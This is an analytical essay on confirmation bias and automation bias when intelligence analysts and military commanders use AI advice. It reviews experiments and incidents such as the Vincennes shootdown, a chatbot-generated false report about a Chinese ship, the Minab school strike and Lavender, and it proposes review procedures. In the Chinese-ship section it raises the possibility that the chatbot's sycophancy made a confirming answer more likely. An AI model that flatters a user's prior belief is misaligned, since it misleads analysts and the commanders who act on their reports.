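To eventually correct a mistaken belief, an analyst must give contrary evidence more than one third of its proper weight when signals are right 75% of the time, and more than two thirds when they are right 60% of the time. An analyst who gives it half its proper weight will eventually correct herself in the first case, but will tend to become surer of her mistake in the second.

The correlation that Cheikes and colleagues found could arise even if participants' earlier scores did not influence their later ratings. A participant who distrusts psychological evidence will give the gun captain few points in one round and rate the psychological evidence low in the next. The significance test also treated 216 pairs of ratings as separate observations, although they came from only 24 people.

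The correlation was weaker among participants with analysis experience (0.23) than among the others (0.47). This suggests that experience may protect against confirmation bias, but about half the participants also used a structured analytic technique, which complicates the comparison.

The order of the evidence may have mattered too. Nothing in the first two rounds contradicted any explanation, and most of the contrary evidence in the last two counted against ramming and the planted device. By the researchers' ratings, friction was the best-supported explanation at the end. Yet participants gave ramming an average of about 40 points after both the first and last rounds, while friction rose only from 27 to 30. Cheikes and colleagues consider this only weak evidence of anchoring, because participants may have judged the items differently from the researchers. If the effect is real, it is a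 problem for organisations that circulate an early report and receive contrary evidence later.

### Seconds to identify an aircraft

Neither of those studies involved AI or varied a deadline. Horowitz and Kahn (2023; journal version 2024) used both AI advice and short time limits in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. Participants practised on five aircraft without a time limit, then judged ten more with 10 or 7 seconds for each. After most answers, they received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the recommendation was right, and they described its source as either extensively tested or still in testing.

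Participants changed their answers after 23% of recommendations. When the advice came from an AI, they switched 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder scenarios. People with a moderate background in AI switched most often, at 25%, compared with 20% for those with the least background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this to the overconfidence of people who know a little about a subject.

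But a high switching rate does not by itself show automation bias. On average, participants got only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft right, barely better than guessing, so they had good reason to take advice. The experiment also can't isolate the effect of time pressure, because difficulty depended on both the time limit and how much of the aircraft was hidden, and the harder scenarios always came last.

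In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They focused on the easier scenarios, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's advice.

| Easier scenarios with AI advice | Cadets | Civilians |
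|---|---|---|
| Number of trials | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong recommendation | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not switch to a correct recommendation | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |

The percentages are shares of all trials with AI advice, right or wrong. If half of the advice was wrong, cadets followed about 8% of wrong recommendations and civilians about 18%. The difference remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores and background in AI. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, while the description made little difference to civilians. Military training may explain this, but the cadets took the survey three years after the civilians, when AI tools were far more common.

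The counts do not support Kahn and colleagues' interpretation of the third row as algorithm aversion, or their conclusion that both groups were more likely to reject correct advice than to accept wrong advice. Each cadet faced five easier scenarios, and 44% of all trials came with AI advice, so about 519 of the easier trials had advice. The table covers 516 trials, so it must include those where the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. Cadets kept their answer in 229 of the roughly 258 trials with correct advice, but many of them were probably right already and had no reason to switch.

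By the same method, someone who kept a wrong answer after the AI endorsed it would count as having correctly rejected wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues could separate out these false confirmations because they had recorded people's first answers, but without confidence ratings they could not tell whether the AI's agreement made people surer of their mistakes.

### What the commander does not see

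An experiment that tests one person's answers also leaves out the steps between that person and whoever acts on the answers. Contrary evidence can be added or lost at each step.

| Step | How contrary evidence can enter | How it can disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Tasking | The commander asks what is at the depot | He asks only about launchers, so nobody looks for crane trucks |
| Query | The analyst asks for evidence on both sides and opens the sources | Her question assumes a launcher, or the system lacks the relevant file |
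| Draft | She includes the evidence against a launcher | She gives it little weight and leaves it out |
| Report | She marks what came from AI and how she checked it | An editor removes these notes to fit a template |
| Command decision | The commander has someone check the original sources | He assumes that someone already has |

Evidence can disappear even if nobody is biased. Suppose a caveat passes through four people, each of whom keeps it 80% of the time. It reaches the commander only 41% of the time (0.8⁴), while the conclusion always does, because it is the reason for the report.

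A report can also lose its provenance, the record of where each statement came from. Suppose one in 10,000 ships that analysts examine carries parts for nuclear weapons. A chatbot flags 90% of the ships that carry such parts, but also one in 1,000 of those that don't. A flagged ship then has only an 8% chance of carrying them. A conventional investigation that also detects 90% of the ships with parts, but wrongly flags only one in 100,000 of the others, would justify 90% confidence. If a commander can't tell which method produced the sentence "the ship is carrying nuclear components", he may be 90% confident when he should be 8% confident.

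The commander may also count one source twice. Suppose he thinks either answer to a yes-or-no question is equally likely, and a chatbot is right 80% of the time on such questions. Its answer should make him 80% sure. If two analysts put that same chatbot answer in separate reports and he treats the reports as independent, he will be 94% sure. This is the correlation neglect described earlier, but here the commander cannot notice the overlap unless the analysts name their source.

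Four cases differ in where the contrary evidence was and in what they show about bias.

| Case | Evidence against the mistaken judgement | Bias shown |
|---|---|---|
| USS Vincennes, 1988 | On the ship's own displays | Probably confirmation bias |
| Chinese ship, spring 2026 | In the intelligence behind the report, which officials checked late | Unknown |
| School in Minab, February 2026 | In a tool with no link to the target database | None established |
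| Lavender, Gaza | Depends on disputed accounts of the checks | None established |

### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. Kahn and colleagues give this as an example of algorithm aversion. In their account, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output.

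The US Navy's 1988 investigation described a different kind of error. The system's recorded data showed the aircraft climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship. They had earlier wrongly attributed a military transponder signal to the airliner and become convinced that it was an Iranian F-14 fighter. The investigators concluded that a crew member had then unconsciously distorted the data to fit the attack he expected, an error they called "scenario fulfillment".

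This is the clearest example of confirmation bias among the four cases. These crew members misreported the machine's output, whereas someone with algorithm aversion reads the output and distrusts it. Their error resembles that of the students in the life-support simulation who "remembered" the nitrogen flow that the wrong diagnosis implied.

Stress may still explain part of the error, since the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats and the crew had only minutes to decide. Stress alone could make people misread an altitude in either direction, while confirmation bias would push the errors towards the expected attack. The reported descent fits confirmation bias, but one incident cannot establish a pattern, especially when crew members could hear one another's reports.

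The 2003 accidents with the Patriot air defence system involved nearly the opposite problem. Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents that killed three people. The system's automated tracking and identification failed, and established practice favoured the automated settings. A rule to trust the system more might have saved Flight 655, but it would have made the Patriot accidents more likely.

### The Chinese ship

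In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that said a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. In September, CNN's Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* that the claim came from an AI chatbot.

*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) summarises what CNN learned from four people familiar with the episode. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest, its list of cargo. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly identified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to write up the finding in the usual format for intelligence reports.

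Commanders treated the report as accurate. Aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials examined the underlying intelligence more closely, found the error and stopped the operation. One source told CNN that the report was "entirely false" and had "almost started a war". CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying.

The public account describes the query, the report and the command decision in some detail, but not what the analyst believed beforehand. If the analyst already suspected a weapons shipment, the chatbot's answer may have seemed to confirm it, and sycophancy in the model could have made that answer more likely. An analyst with no suspicion may have deferred to the chatbot. This would be automation bias only if evidence against the answer was available, for example if the manifest intelligence pointed to some other cargo and the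 analyst did not compare the two. The analyst may also have checked the answer and found nothing to contradict it. Attributing the case to confirmation bias would mean guessing at that earlier belief.

The case gives better evidence about provenance. Formatting the findings with AI made them look like conventional intelligence but added no information about the cargo. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, officials did not learn that AI had produced the contents until they examined the report during the preparations. If the first page had included that information, they might have examined the intelligence before sending up aircraft.

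### The school in Minab

In late February 2026, a missile hit an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed an estimated 120 children. US investigators considered American forces likely responsible. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, based mainly on Los Angeles Times reporting, describes how the people choosing targets did not receive evidence about the building.

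The United States had classified the building as an Iranian naval facility. In 2019, an analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not connected to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating the database, and the New York Times reported that the imagery they used was seven years old.

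The missing note is not evidence of confirmation bias, because people cannot discount a note they have never seen. A commander who relied on the database would have shown automation bias only if other contrary evidence was available, and some may have been. Targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that automated comparison with services such as Google Maps could flag outdated entries. The military also has an optional procedure, target vetting, for checking the intelligence behind a target. It is unclear whether anyone used it for this strike, though a former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable to skip it on the first day of a campaign.

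Repeated reviews add little if every reviewer uses the same old picture. They may catch an earlier reviewer's mistake in reading it, but no reviewer can tell from it that a building has since become a school.

Even a slow rate of change matters when a target list is long. If 1% of the buildings in a database changed use each year, a list of 1,000 would contain about 68 outdated entries after seven years, even if every analyst had read the original imagery correctly.

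The role of AI is harder to establish. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude, built into Palantir's Maven Smart System, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war, but that does not show that the school was one of them. Even if it was, the failure to connect the note to the database came first, and a human targeting team relying on the same database could have made the same mistake.

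### Lavender

In April 2024, the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that the Israeli army was using an AI system called Lavender to mark suspected militants in Gaza for attack. Intelligence officers told the outlets they often spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The army denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict who was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

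The claim that operators had only seconds to decide is "likely incorrect", according to Kahn and colleagues, who cite later reporting by the Washington Post. In their view, Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders would accept. Lowering that level would put more names on a list, including more mistaken ones, even if every operator followed the rules carefully.

If the 20-second checks happened as reported, they could have caught few errors. Suppose the system marks 100 people as targets, ten of them wrongly, and one of those ten is a woman. An operator who checks only the target's sex removes her, leaving nine errors among 99 people, so the share of errors falls only from 10% to 9.1%.

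The outcome would be much the same whether or not an operator in this position was biased. The responsibility would lie mainly with whoever decided what the check should cover and how long it should take, as with Jovchevski and colleagues' point about unreasonable workloads. Kahn and colleagues similarly distinguish an operator's automation bias from procedures that require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants.

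### Why incidents cannot give rates

Four cases do not show how often bias causes errors in military work, and more cases would not help without the total number of reports. Nobody outside the organisations knows how many AI-assisted reports analysts write or how many of them are wrong. The Maritime Executive reports that, according to CNN's sources, comparable errors had happened before, but it does not give the number of errors or the number of reports.

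Studying only incidents can also make a common condition look like a cause. Suppose analysts write 900 reports under a deadline, of which nine are wrong, and 100 without a deadline, of which one is wrong. An investigator who looks only at the ten errors will find that nine happened under a deadline, even though the error rate is 1% with or without a deadline.

The errors that become public are probably not typical either. Imagine 20 false reports, half of which surprise the commander and half of which match what he expects. If officials recheck 80% of the surprising reports and 20% of the expected ones, they will catch eight of the former and two of the latter. Anyone relying on the public record would then conclude that people seldom accept a false report because it fits their expectations, even though those errors were just as common. The claim about the Chinese ship drew attention because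 it led to a military operation, whereas a false report that a ship's cargo was routine would probably have been filed without further checks.

### The same outcome without bias

A detailed account of a single incident may still fit several explanations, including high tempo. Checking 1,000 targets for half an hour each takes 500 hours of work, or one 12-hour shift for about 42 people. At 20 seconds each, one person could finish in under six hours. Commanders who need 1,000 targets in a day must therefore either assign a large staff or accept shallow checks.

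AI lets a military find targets with far fewer people. Kahn and colleagues report that a US Army corps using Maven matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell with only 20 people, where the earlier cell had relied on more than 2,000. The smaller team may be just as accurate on average, but it has fewer people who might know that a building has become a school.

Trust in a familiar format can also look like bias. A standard report used to take some work to produce, so proper formatting was weak evidence of care. Suppose 95% of careful analysts formatted their reports properly, compared with 30% of careless ones. Proper formatting would then multiply the odds that an analyst had been careful by about 3. If AI lets 95% of careless analysts produce the same format, it will no longer change those odds. A commander who learned to trust the format when it was informative may need time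 to notice the change.

Separating these explanations takes records from before and during the work, which news reports rarely include.

| Explanation | What would have happened | Records that would help show it |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation bias | The analyst accepted the answer because it fitted an earlier suspicion | Notes or messages from before the query, and how the analyst treated answers that did not fit |
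| Automation bias | The analyst followed the answer although contrary evidence was available | A list of the files within reach and those the analyst opened |
| Tempo | The analyst had no time for an adequate check | Deadlines, the length of the queue and the time spent on similar reports |
| Lost provenance | Later readers could not tell that the claim came from AI | Successive drafts, with any source notes that someone removed |
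| Trust in format | Readers assumed that a standard report had passed the usual checks | The questions they asked about this report and about less polished ones |

An intelligence error can have several causes. An analyst who suspects a weapons shipment may accept a chatbot's answer too quickly because she is busy, and her commander may then trust the result because of its format. Removing any one of these causes might have prevented the error, so looking for a single cause may not be useful.

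### Official responses

Neither the Pentagon nor the Special Operations Command's Pacific branch answered CNN's requests for comment on the ship. US Central Command, which is responsible for forces in the Middle East, did not immediately respond either, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). A spokesperson for the Defense Intelligence Agency, which runs the target database, referred to its analysts' thorough work but did not directly address the database's flaws.

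After CNN's story appeared, the Democratic senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, according to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026). They asked that inspectors general, the officials who investigate agencies from within, have unrestricted access to examine the reported failures. Their letter cited the Minab strike and the aborted boarding, and voiced concern that agencies had prioritized the speed of AI adoption. The senators relied on press reports for both incidents and released no independent evidence about them.

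The Pentagon's principles already require that military AI be traceable and that staff use it with appropriate judgement. But Schuler, summarising CNN, reports that military and intelligence organisations use different systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying AI output. An inspector general could compare those procedures and obtain the drafts and chat logs from the ship case. The logs would show what the analyst asked, but establishing what the analyst already believed would require notes or messages from before the first query.

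## Ways to make contrary evidence count

Inspectors general can examine a false report only after someone has written it, but analysts and the people who design their tools can act earlier. They can change when the AI's answer appears, who settles a disagreement, or what a person has to consider before accepting advice. In experiments, these changes often made people better at rejecting the AI's wrong advice but worse at accepting its right advice, so overall accuracy improved little or not at all. Very few of these experiments tested people under a deadline.

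### When to show the AI's answer

An analyst who records her own answer before seeing the software's can't simply copy it, but her answer can then bias how she reads the software's advice. In Swaroop and colleagues' experiment, people solving puzzles under time pressure followed fewer of the AI's bad recommendations when they answered first, but they spent 14 seconds longer on each puzzle.

In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) tested two compromises: showing the AI's answer only on request, or only after a disagreement. Participants judged, with no time limit, whether two photographs showed the same person. The AI judged 92.5% of the pairs correctly, but participants knew only that it could make mistakes.

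In one experiment, 80 people saw the AI's answer immediately for half of the pairs and had to press a key to see it for the other half. They pressed the key for 27% of those pairs, and their overall accuracy was about the same either way. They followed the advice more often when they had asked for it, probably because they asked when they were unsure. When they didn't ask, they avoided the AI's mistakes but also missed its corrections. An analyst who is confident in a wrong answer is unlikely to ask, so advice on request is probably least helpful to people who are most attached to their own view.

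In another experiment, 86 people judged some pairs with the AI's answer on the screen from the start. For other pairs, they answered first and saw the AI's answer only if it contradicted theirs. They could then change their answer.

| Share of all decisions | AI's answer shown at once | AI's answer shown only after disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected right advice | 5.6% | 4.0% |
| Accepted wrong advice | 2.1% | 0.9% |
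| Made the AI's mistake without seeing its answer | – | 1.9% |
| Correct | 92.3% | 93.2% |

The difference in overall accuracy could be due to chance. Showing the answer only after a disagreement reduced both kinds of error in handling advice, but it did not address mistakes that participants shared with the AI. When the AI was wrong, 26% of participants' first answers contained the same mistake, and nothing prompted them to look again. Participants knew that the AI's answer appeared only when it differed from theirs, so when it did not appear, they could infer that the AI agreed. These false confirmations made up 28% of the remaining errors.

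An organisation could have a colleague recheck a random sample of the cases where the analyst and the software agree. In the earlier example with correlated errors, they agree on 160 of 200 photographs and are both wrong about 30 of those. A colleague who rechecked 16 of the 160 would find about three of the shared mistakes. About 27 would remain, but the organisation could estimate how often agreed answers are wrong. No experiment described here has tested this, with or without a deadline.

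### Settling disagreements by rule

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) studied a rule called the hybrid confirmation tree, in which a person and an AI answer separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person answers without seeing the AI's advice, and the majority decides. The first person never has to decide how far to trust the AI, so neither confirmation bias nor automation bias can distort that choice.

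To compare this rule with ordinary advice, suppose a person working alone is right with probability p and the AI with probability q, and that their errors are independent. When the AI contradicts her, she follows a share h of its right advice and a share f of its wrong advice. If she never changes her mind after agreement, her accuracy with advice is

pq + p(1 − q)(1 − f) + (1 − p)qh

The terms cover the cases where both are right, where she rightly keeps her answer, and where she rightly changes it. Under the rule, a second person with the same accuracy p settles the disagreements:

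pq + p(1 − q)p + (1 − p)qp

In the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, people adopted only 34% of the right advice that contradicted them and rejected 80% of the wrong advice, so h is 0.34 and f is 0.20. For the analyst who is right 70% of the time and has software that is right 80% of the time, this gives:

- With advice: 0.56 + 0.14 × 0.80 + 0.24 × 0.34 = 75.4%
- With the rule: 0.56 + 0.14 × 0.70 + 0.24 × 0.70 = 82.6%

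She does worse with advice than the software would alone. The rule does slightly better than the software, but it requires a second opinion on 38% of the photographs, or 76 extra judgements in a queue of 200.

The ten datasets contained over 41,000 human decisions on subjects such as skin cancer, deepfake videos and whether offenders would be rearrested. The rule was more accurate than advice in every dataset, by between 0.2 and 6.6 percentage points. It needed a second person in 20% to 49% of cases. Pairing people with a strong tie-breaker raised accuracy most, so an organisation with few experts could save them for disputed cases.

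Part of the gain comes from the extra labour, since people who received advice had no colleague to consult. Berger and colleagues simulated the rule by combining answers that people had already given. But a real tie-breaker would know that someone had disagreed with the AI, and might guess which answer the AI had given. Mixing some undisputed cases into the tie-breaker's queue would prevent this.

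The rule also works less well when people and the AI find the same cases difficult. In disputed cases, tie-breakers confirmed 71% of the AI's right answers but rejected only 47% of its wrong ones. When the AI was wrong, the rule was about 12 points less accurate than ordinary advice, but it was more accurate overall because the AI was right 77% of the time. In the example with correlated errors, the same tie-breaker rates would bring accuracy to 78%, slightly below the software's own 80%. The rule would also accept all of the shared mistakes.

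### Making people think before they accept

If no second person is available, a tool can be designed to make one person think harder. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three "cognitive forcing functions", which interrupt a quick decision. Participants had to answer before they saw the AI's suggestion, click a button to see it, or wait 30 seconds for it to appear.

The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. The simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately, and others worked without the AI.

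| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Picked the AI's ingredient when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing reduced overreliance, but people still did much worse on the AI's mistakes than they would have without the AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people picked the right ingredient about 67% of the time with cognitive forcing and 72% without it. An organisation whose AI is right much more often than 75% of the time could therefore lose accuracy by using cognitive forcing.

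The three designs did not differ significantly, so the fastest may be good enough. A 30-second wait would add 100 minutes to a queue of 200 images, unless analysts used the time to study each image. Buçinca and colleagues expected people to form a hypothesis during the wait and then check whether the AI's explanation supported it. Forming a hypothesis first prevents copying but leaves room for confirmation bias. The experiment measured whether people followed wrong suggestions, not how they read the explanations.

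People tended to catch more of the AI's mistakes with the designs they liked and trusted less. Analysts' opinions of a new tool in a pilot are therefore a poor guide to whether it helps them spot the AI's errors. Buçinca and colleagues also report that cognitive forcing mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, the share who got both the ingredient and its replacement right rose from 2% to 11% in this group and from 3% to 6% among the others. But both groups improved by similar amounts at picking the ingredient, from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%, so the evidence for this difference is weak.

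A more direct remedy for confirmation bias is to consider the opposite. *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) describes a 1984 experiment by Lord, Lepper and Preston in which people discounted conflicting evidence less when they imagined how they would have responded if the same evidence had pointed the other way. An analyst who dismisses a dark line as a shadow could ask whether she would have dismissed an equally faint outline of a missile tube. The question takes only seconds, which makes it attractive under a deadline, but its usefulness here is inferred from research that did not involve AI advice.

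Ha and Kim tested remedies for confirmation bias with an AI that explained its output. They compared four debiasing conditions, each with three types of explanation. Giving users information in advance reduced the bias. Text explanations raised trust more than visual ones did, though more trust doesn't help when the AI is wrong. Text explanations were also particularly useful to people who decided quickly, but people may decide quickly because they find a case easy rather than because they have a deadline.

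A prompt helps only if it leads to evidence that could contradict the answer. Many of the research suggestions in Recchia and colleagues' experiment did not lead to such evidence. The analyst could respond to "Check the vehicle's features" by looking at the camouflage net again, whereas "Look for a crane arm in last week's photograph" directs her to evidence that could show she is wrong.

### Showing the evidence on both sides

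In 2023, the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed evaluative AI, in which decision support software shows people the evidence for and against each answer they are considering, instead of starting with a recommendation. The analyst would see the case against a launcher even if she had only asked about launchers, and she would have no recommendation to copy.

However, separate lists of evidence for and against can mislead a reader who counts the items. Suppose the software lists five weak points in favour of a launcher, each of which multiplies the odds by 1.2, and one strong point against, which divides them by 10. The five points together multiply the odds by about 2.5, so all six points cut the odds to about a quarter. A hurried reader who saw five points against one would probably conclude the opposite. The display should therefore show how strong each point is, or at least put the strongest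 first.

The layout can also affect what people look at. Dhami and colleagues cite an experiment by Cook and Smallman in which graphical displays reduced the attention that naval personnel paid to confirming evidence. Reading the evidence on both sides takes longer than reading a label, so a tight deadline could remove much of the benefit, but this too is an inference.

### Several AI advisers

Another way to bring in contrary evidence is to ask more than one AI. In *More Isn't Always Better*, 260 people predicted people's incomes, whether defendants would reoffend, or whether speed daters would want to meet again, with advice from one, three or five AIs. Each AI was right 70% of the time. Three advisers gave better results than one in two of the three tasks. On incomes, for example, average accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.7%. Five advisers gave no significant improvement over one in any task.

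If the AIs' errors had been independent, a majority of three would have been right 78% of the time and a majority of five 84%. But they were all trained on the same 500 cases, so their agreement was weaker evidence. An analyst who asks three chatbots the same question may face the same problem if the chatbots were trained on similar material.

Unanimous advice was hard to resist. The table covers the cases where a participant's first answer differed from the majority of three AIs.

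| | All three AIs agreed | One AI dissented |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted the majority's right answer: income | 90% | 46% |
| Adopted the majority's right answer: reoffending | 54% | 31% |
| Adopted the majority's right answer: dating | 59% | 37% |
| Kept a right answer against a wrong majority: income | 21% | 60% |
| Kept a right answer against a wrong majority: reoffending | 42% | 75% |
| Kept a right answer against a wrong majority: dating | 32% | 65% |

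A dissenting AI made people more willing to stand by their own answers, whether those answers were right or wrong. People were also less confident when the AIs disagreed and more confident when the AIs all agreed. When five AIs split three to two, people were no more accurate than before they saw the advice.

The researchers did not assign dissent at random. The AIs probably disagreed more often on difficult cases, where a majority deserves less trust, so some of this caution was reasonable. Participants also read the advisers' explanations one after another, which an analyst with only seconds per image could not do.

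Organisations sometimes appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the favoured answer, and a chatbot could easily play this part. But if a chatbot always objects, whether the analyst is right or wrong, she learns nothing from the fact that it objects. Its objections help only if they point to something she can check. For example, if it objects that the vehicle's wheels are too close together for a launcher, she can measure the gap, but she learns nothing new from a warning that the photograph might mislead her.

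### The analysis of competing hypotheses

Intelligence organisations had methods for countering confirmation bias long before chatbots existed. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, developed the best known of these, the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). The analyst lists the possible explanations as columns and the evidence as rows, then rates how well each item fits each explanation. She sets aside items that fit every explanation equally well. She then judges the most likely explanation to be the one with the least evidence against it, not the one with the most evidence for it. Finally, she tests how far her conclusion depends on her assumptions and lists future observations that could change it.

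For the vehicle at the depot, a matrix might look like this:

| Evidence | Missile launcher | Fuel truck | Crane truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| A camouflage net covers the vehicle | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| There are no hoses or storage tanks nearby | Consistent | Inconsistent | Consistent |
| A dark line above the cab resembles a crane arm | Inconsistent | Inconsistent | Consistent |
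| The software's label is "missile launcher" | Consistent | Inconsistent | Inconsistent |
| Inconsistent items | 1 | 3 | 1 |

An analyst who suspected a launcher might have counted the net as support. With the matrix, she has to ask whether the net would also fit a crane truck, and she sets it aside because it would. She can rule out the fuel truck with some confidence, but the evidence fits the launcher and the crane truck equally well.

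Suppose a dark line like this appears in 60% of photographs of crane trucks and 10% of photographs of launchers. The line then favours a crane truck by 6 to 1. If the software labels 80% of launchers and 20% of crane trucks "missile launcher", that label favours a launcher by 4 to 1. If the two clues are independent, together they favour a crane truck by 1.5 to 1. If the depot has three crane trucks for every launcher, the odds rise to 4.5 to 1, an 82% chance that the vehicle is a crane truck. ACH lets analysts rate an item as highly inconsistent, but it has no guidance on how to decide this or how to use base rates such as the ratio of crane trucks to launchers.

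Dhami and colleagues tested analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) on 50 analysts at a UK intelligence organisation, who had an average of 14 months' experience. Half of them, chosen at random, received half a day of training in the method. All the analysts then had to work out which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to, using 12 pieces of information and each tribe's share of the population. By Bayes' rule, the most likely tribe had a probability of 46%.

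| | Trained in ACH | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Considered how well each item separated the tribes | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Used the tribes' population shares | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Ranked two or more tribes as equally likely | 20 of 25 | 3 of 16 |
| Chose the most likely tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

The training made analysts more aware of which evidence was informative, but not more accurate. Most also did not follow the method fully. Only five relied solely on inconsistent evidence, as ACH requires, while 19 added up the evidence on both sides. Nine reached a conclusion that did not match their own matrix. The future observations they listed were about as likely to support their conclusion as to contradict it.

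This was a weak test of whether ACH reduces confirmation bias, because the analysts received all the evidence at once and had no earlier view to defend. The untrained analysts also showed little of the bias. Of the 20 whose method was clear, just four added up only the supporting evidence.

In Cheikes and colleagues' study of a battleship explosion, where evidence arrived in rounds, analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) reduced the bias only among people without experience as analysts. The version that the UK Cabinet Office taught to intelligence staff had no statistically significant effect on confirmation bias in an experiment. In *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making*, Maegherman, Ask and colleagues taught 191 law students either ACH or general information about biases, then had them assess a criminal suspect. Both groups mostly chose questions that could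 clear the suspect, and only about a third of the students who had learned ACH reported using its matrix.

Combining several analysts' judgements has produced more promising results. In *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) analysed the probabilities that the same 50 analysts gave for the four tribes. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100%, then combining them across analysts, reduced the average error by 61%.

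Averaging works because some people guess too high and others too low. If the true probability is 46% and two analysts say 30% and 60%, their errors are 16 and 14 points, but their average is off by only one point. This benefit would shrink if every analyst started from the same chatbot's draft. Averaging also takes several analysts, which a team with a ten-minute deadline may not have.

### Training and official guidance

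Training happens in advance, so it takes no time at the moment of decision. Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, gave a training session of about 40 minutes to 71 people who assess risks such as floods and terrorism for a European government, and to 118 students. The session consisted of a lecture on biases and a group exercise that simulated NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. Both groups showed less confirmation bias afterwards, though neither group's bias disappeared.

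Everyone received the training, so some of the improvement may have come from taking a similar test twice. The test also counted it as confirmation bias when people chose to look for evidence that would fit a hypothesis rather than refute it. Klayman and Ha showed that looking for a fit can be a good strategy, so a lower score does not necessarily mean better analysis. The study did not involve AI advice or a deadline.

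Both groups rated themselves as less biased than average, and these ratings were unrelated to their scores. Telling analysts to watch for their own bias is therefore unlikely to be enough. A procedure that requires them to write down what would prove them wrong does not depend on their noticing their own bias.

Official manuals have relied heavily on ACH. According to Dhami and colleagues, the US government's *Tradecraft Primer* of 2009 and the UK Ministry of Defence's *Quick Wins for Busy Analysts* of 2013 both recommend it. The British handbook changes the method considerably. Analysts score how likely each piece of evidence would be if a hypothesis were true, then add up the scores. Comparing these likelihoods across hypotheses shows which of them the evidence favours, but adding scores only roughly approximates multiplying likelihoods, and the method still leaves out base rates. Both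 manuals predate chatbots that can produce a hypothesis, the evidence for it and the finished report.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, puts more responsibility on organisations. In a 2024 report on automation bias, it advised them to set standards for how well users must understand a system, keep interface design consistent, and review their policies regularly. These measures don't take up an analyst's time on a particular case, but they may determine whether she knows which kinds of mistakes the software makes.

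### One case, two deadlines

Suppose a commander asks whether a vehicle at a depot is a missile launcher, and the only realistic alternative is a crane truck. An analyst has today's photograph, a software label she has not opened yet, and a clearer photograph of the same vehicle from last week. From today's photograph, she is 70% sure it is a launcher. Her errors overlap with the software's, as in the example with correlated errors.

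When she has ten minutes, she writes down her answer and her confidence, then opens the label straight away, because people with ten minutes in Zhi and colleagues' experiment did worst when they got access to a chatbot only near the end. The label is "missile launcher", which should raise her confidence only to 81%.

She then writes down that a crane arm would count against a launcher, and spends five minutes looking for one in last week's photograph. If the vehicle is a crane truck, she has an 80% chance of seeing the arm. If it is a launcher, she has a 5% chance of mistaking something else for an arm. Finding no arm would raise her confidence that it is a launcher to 95%, while finding one would lower it to 21%. The check is worth five minutes because the result could change her report.

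She uses the last two minutes to report her confidence, the software's label, what she checked and what she had no time to check. If last week's photograph is missing, she reports 81% and says that nobody has checked the label against another source. The commander can then decide whether to wait.

When she has two hours, she studies both photographs before she opens the label. Participants in Zhi and colleagues' study wrote more balanced essays when they had 20 minutes alone before they could use the chatbot. She also has time to make a matrix, and she includes the number of launchers and crane trucks normally at the depot. A colleague who has seen neither her answer nor the label judges the photographs separately. If she consults a chatbot, she asks what the vehicle could be, without mentioning launchers, and opens the sources it cites.

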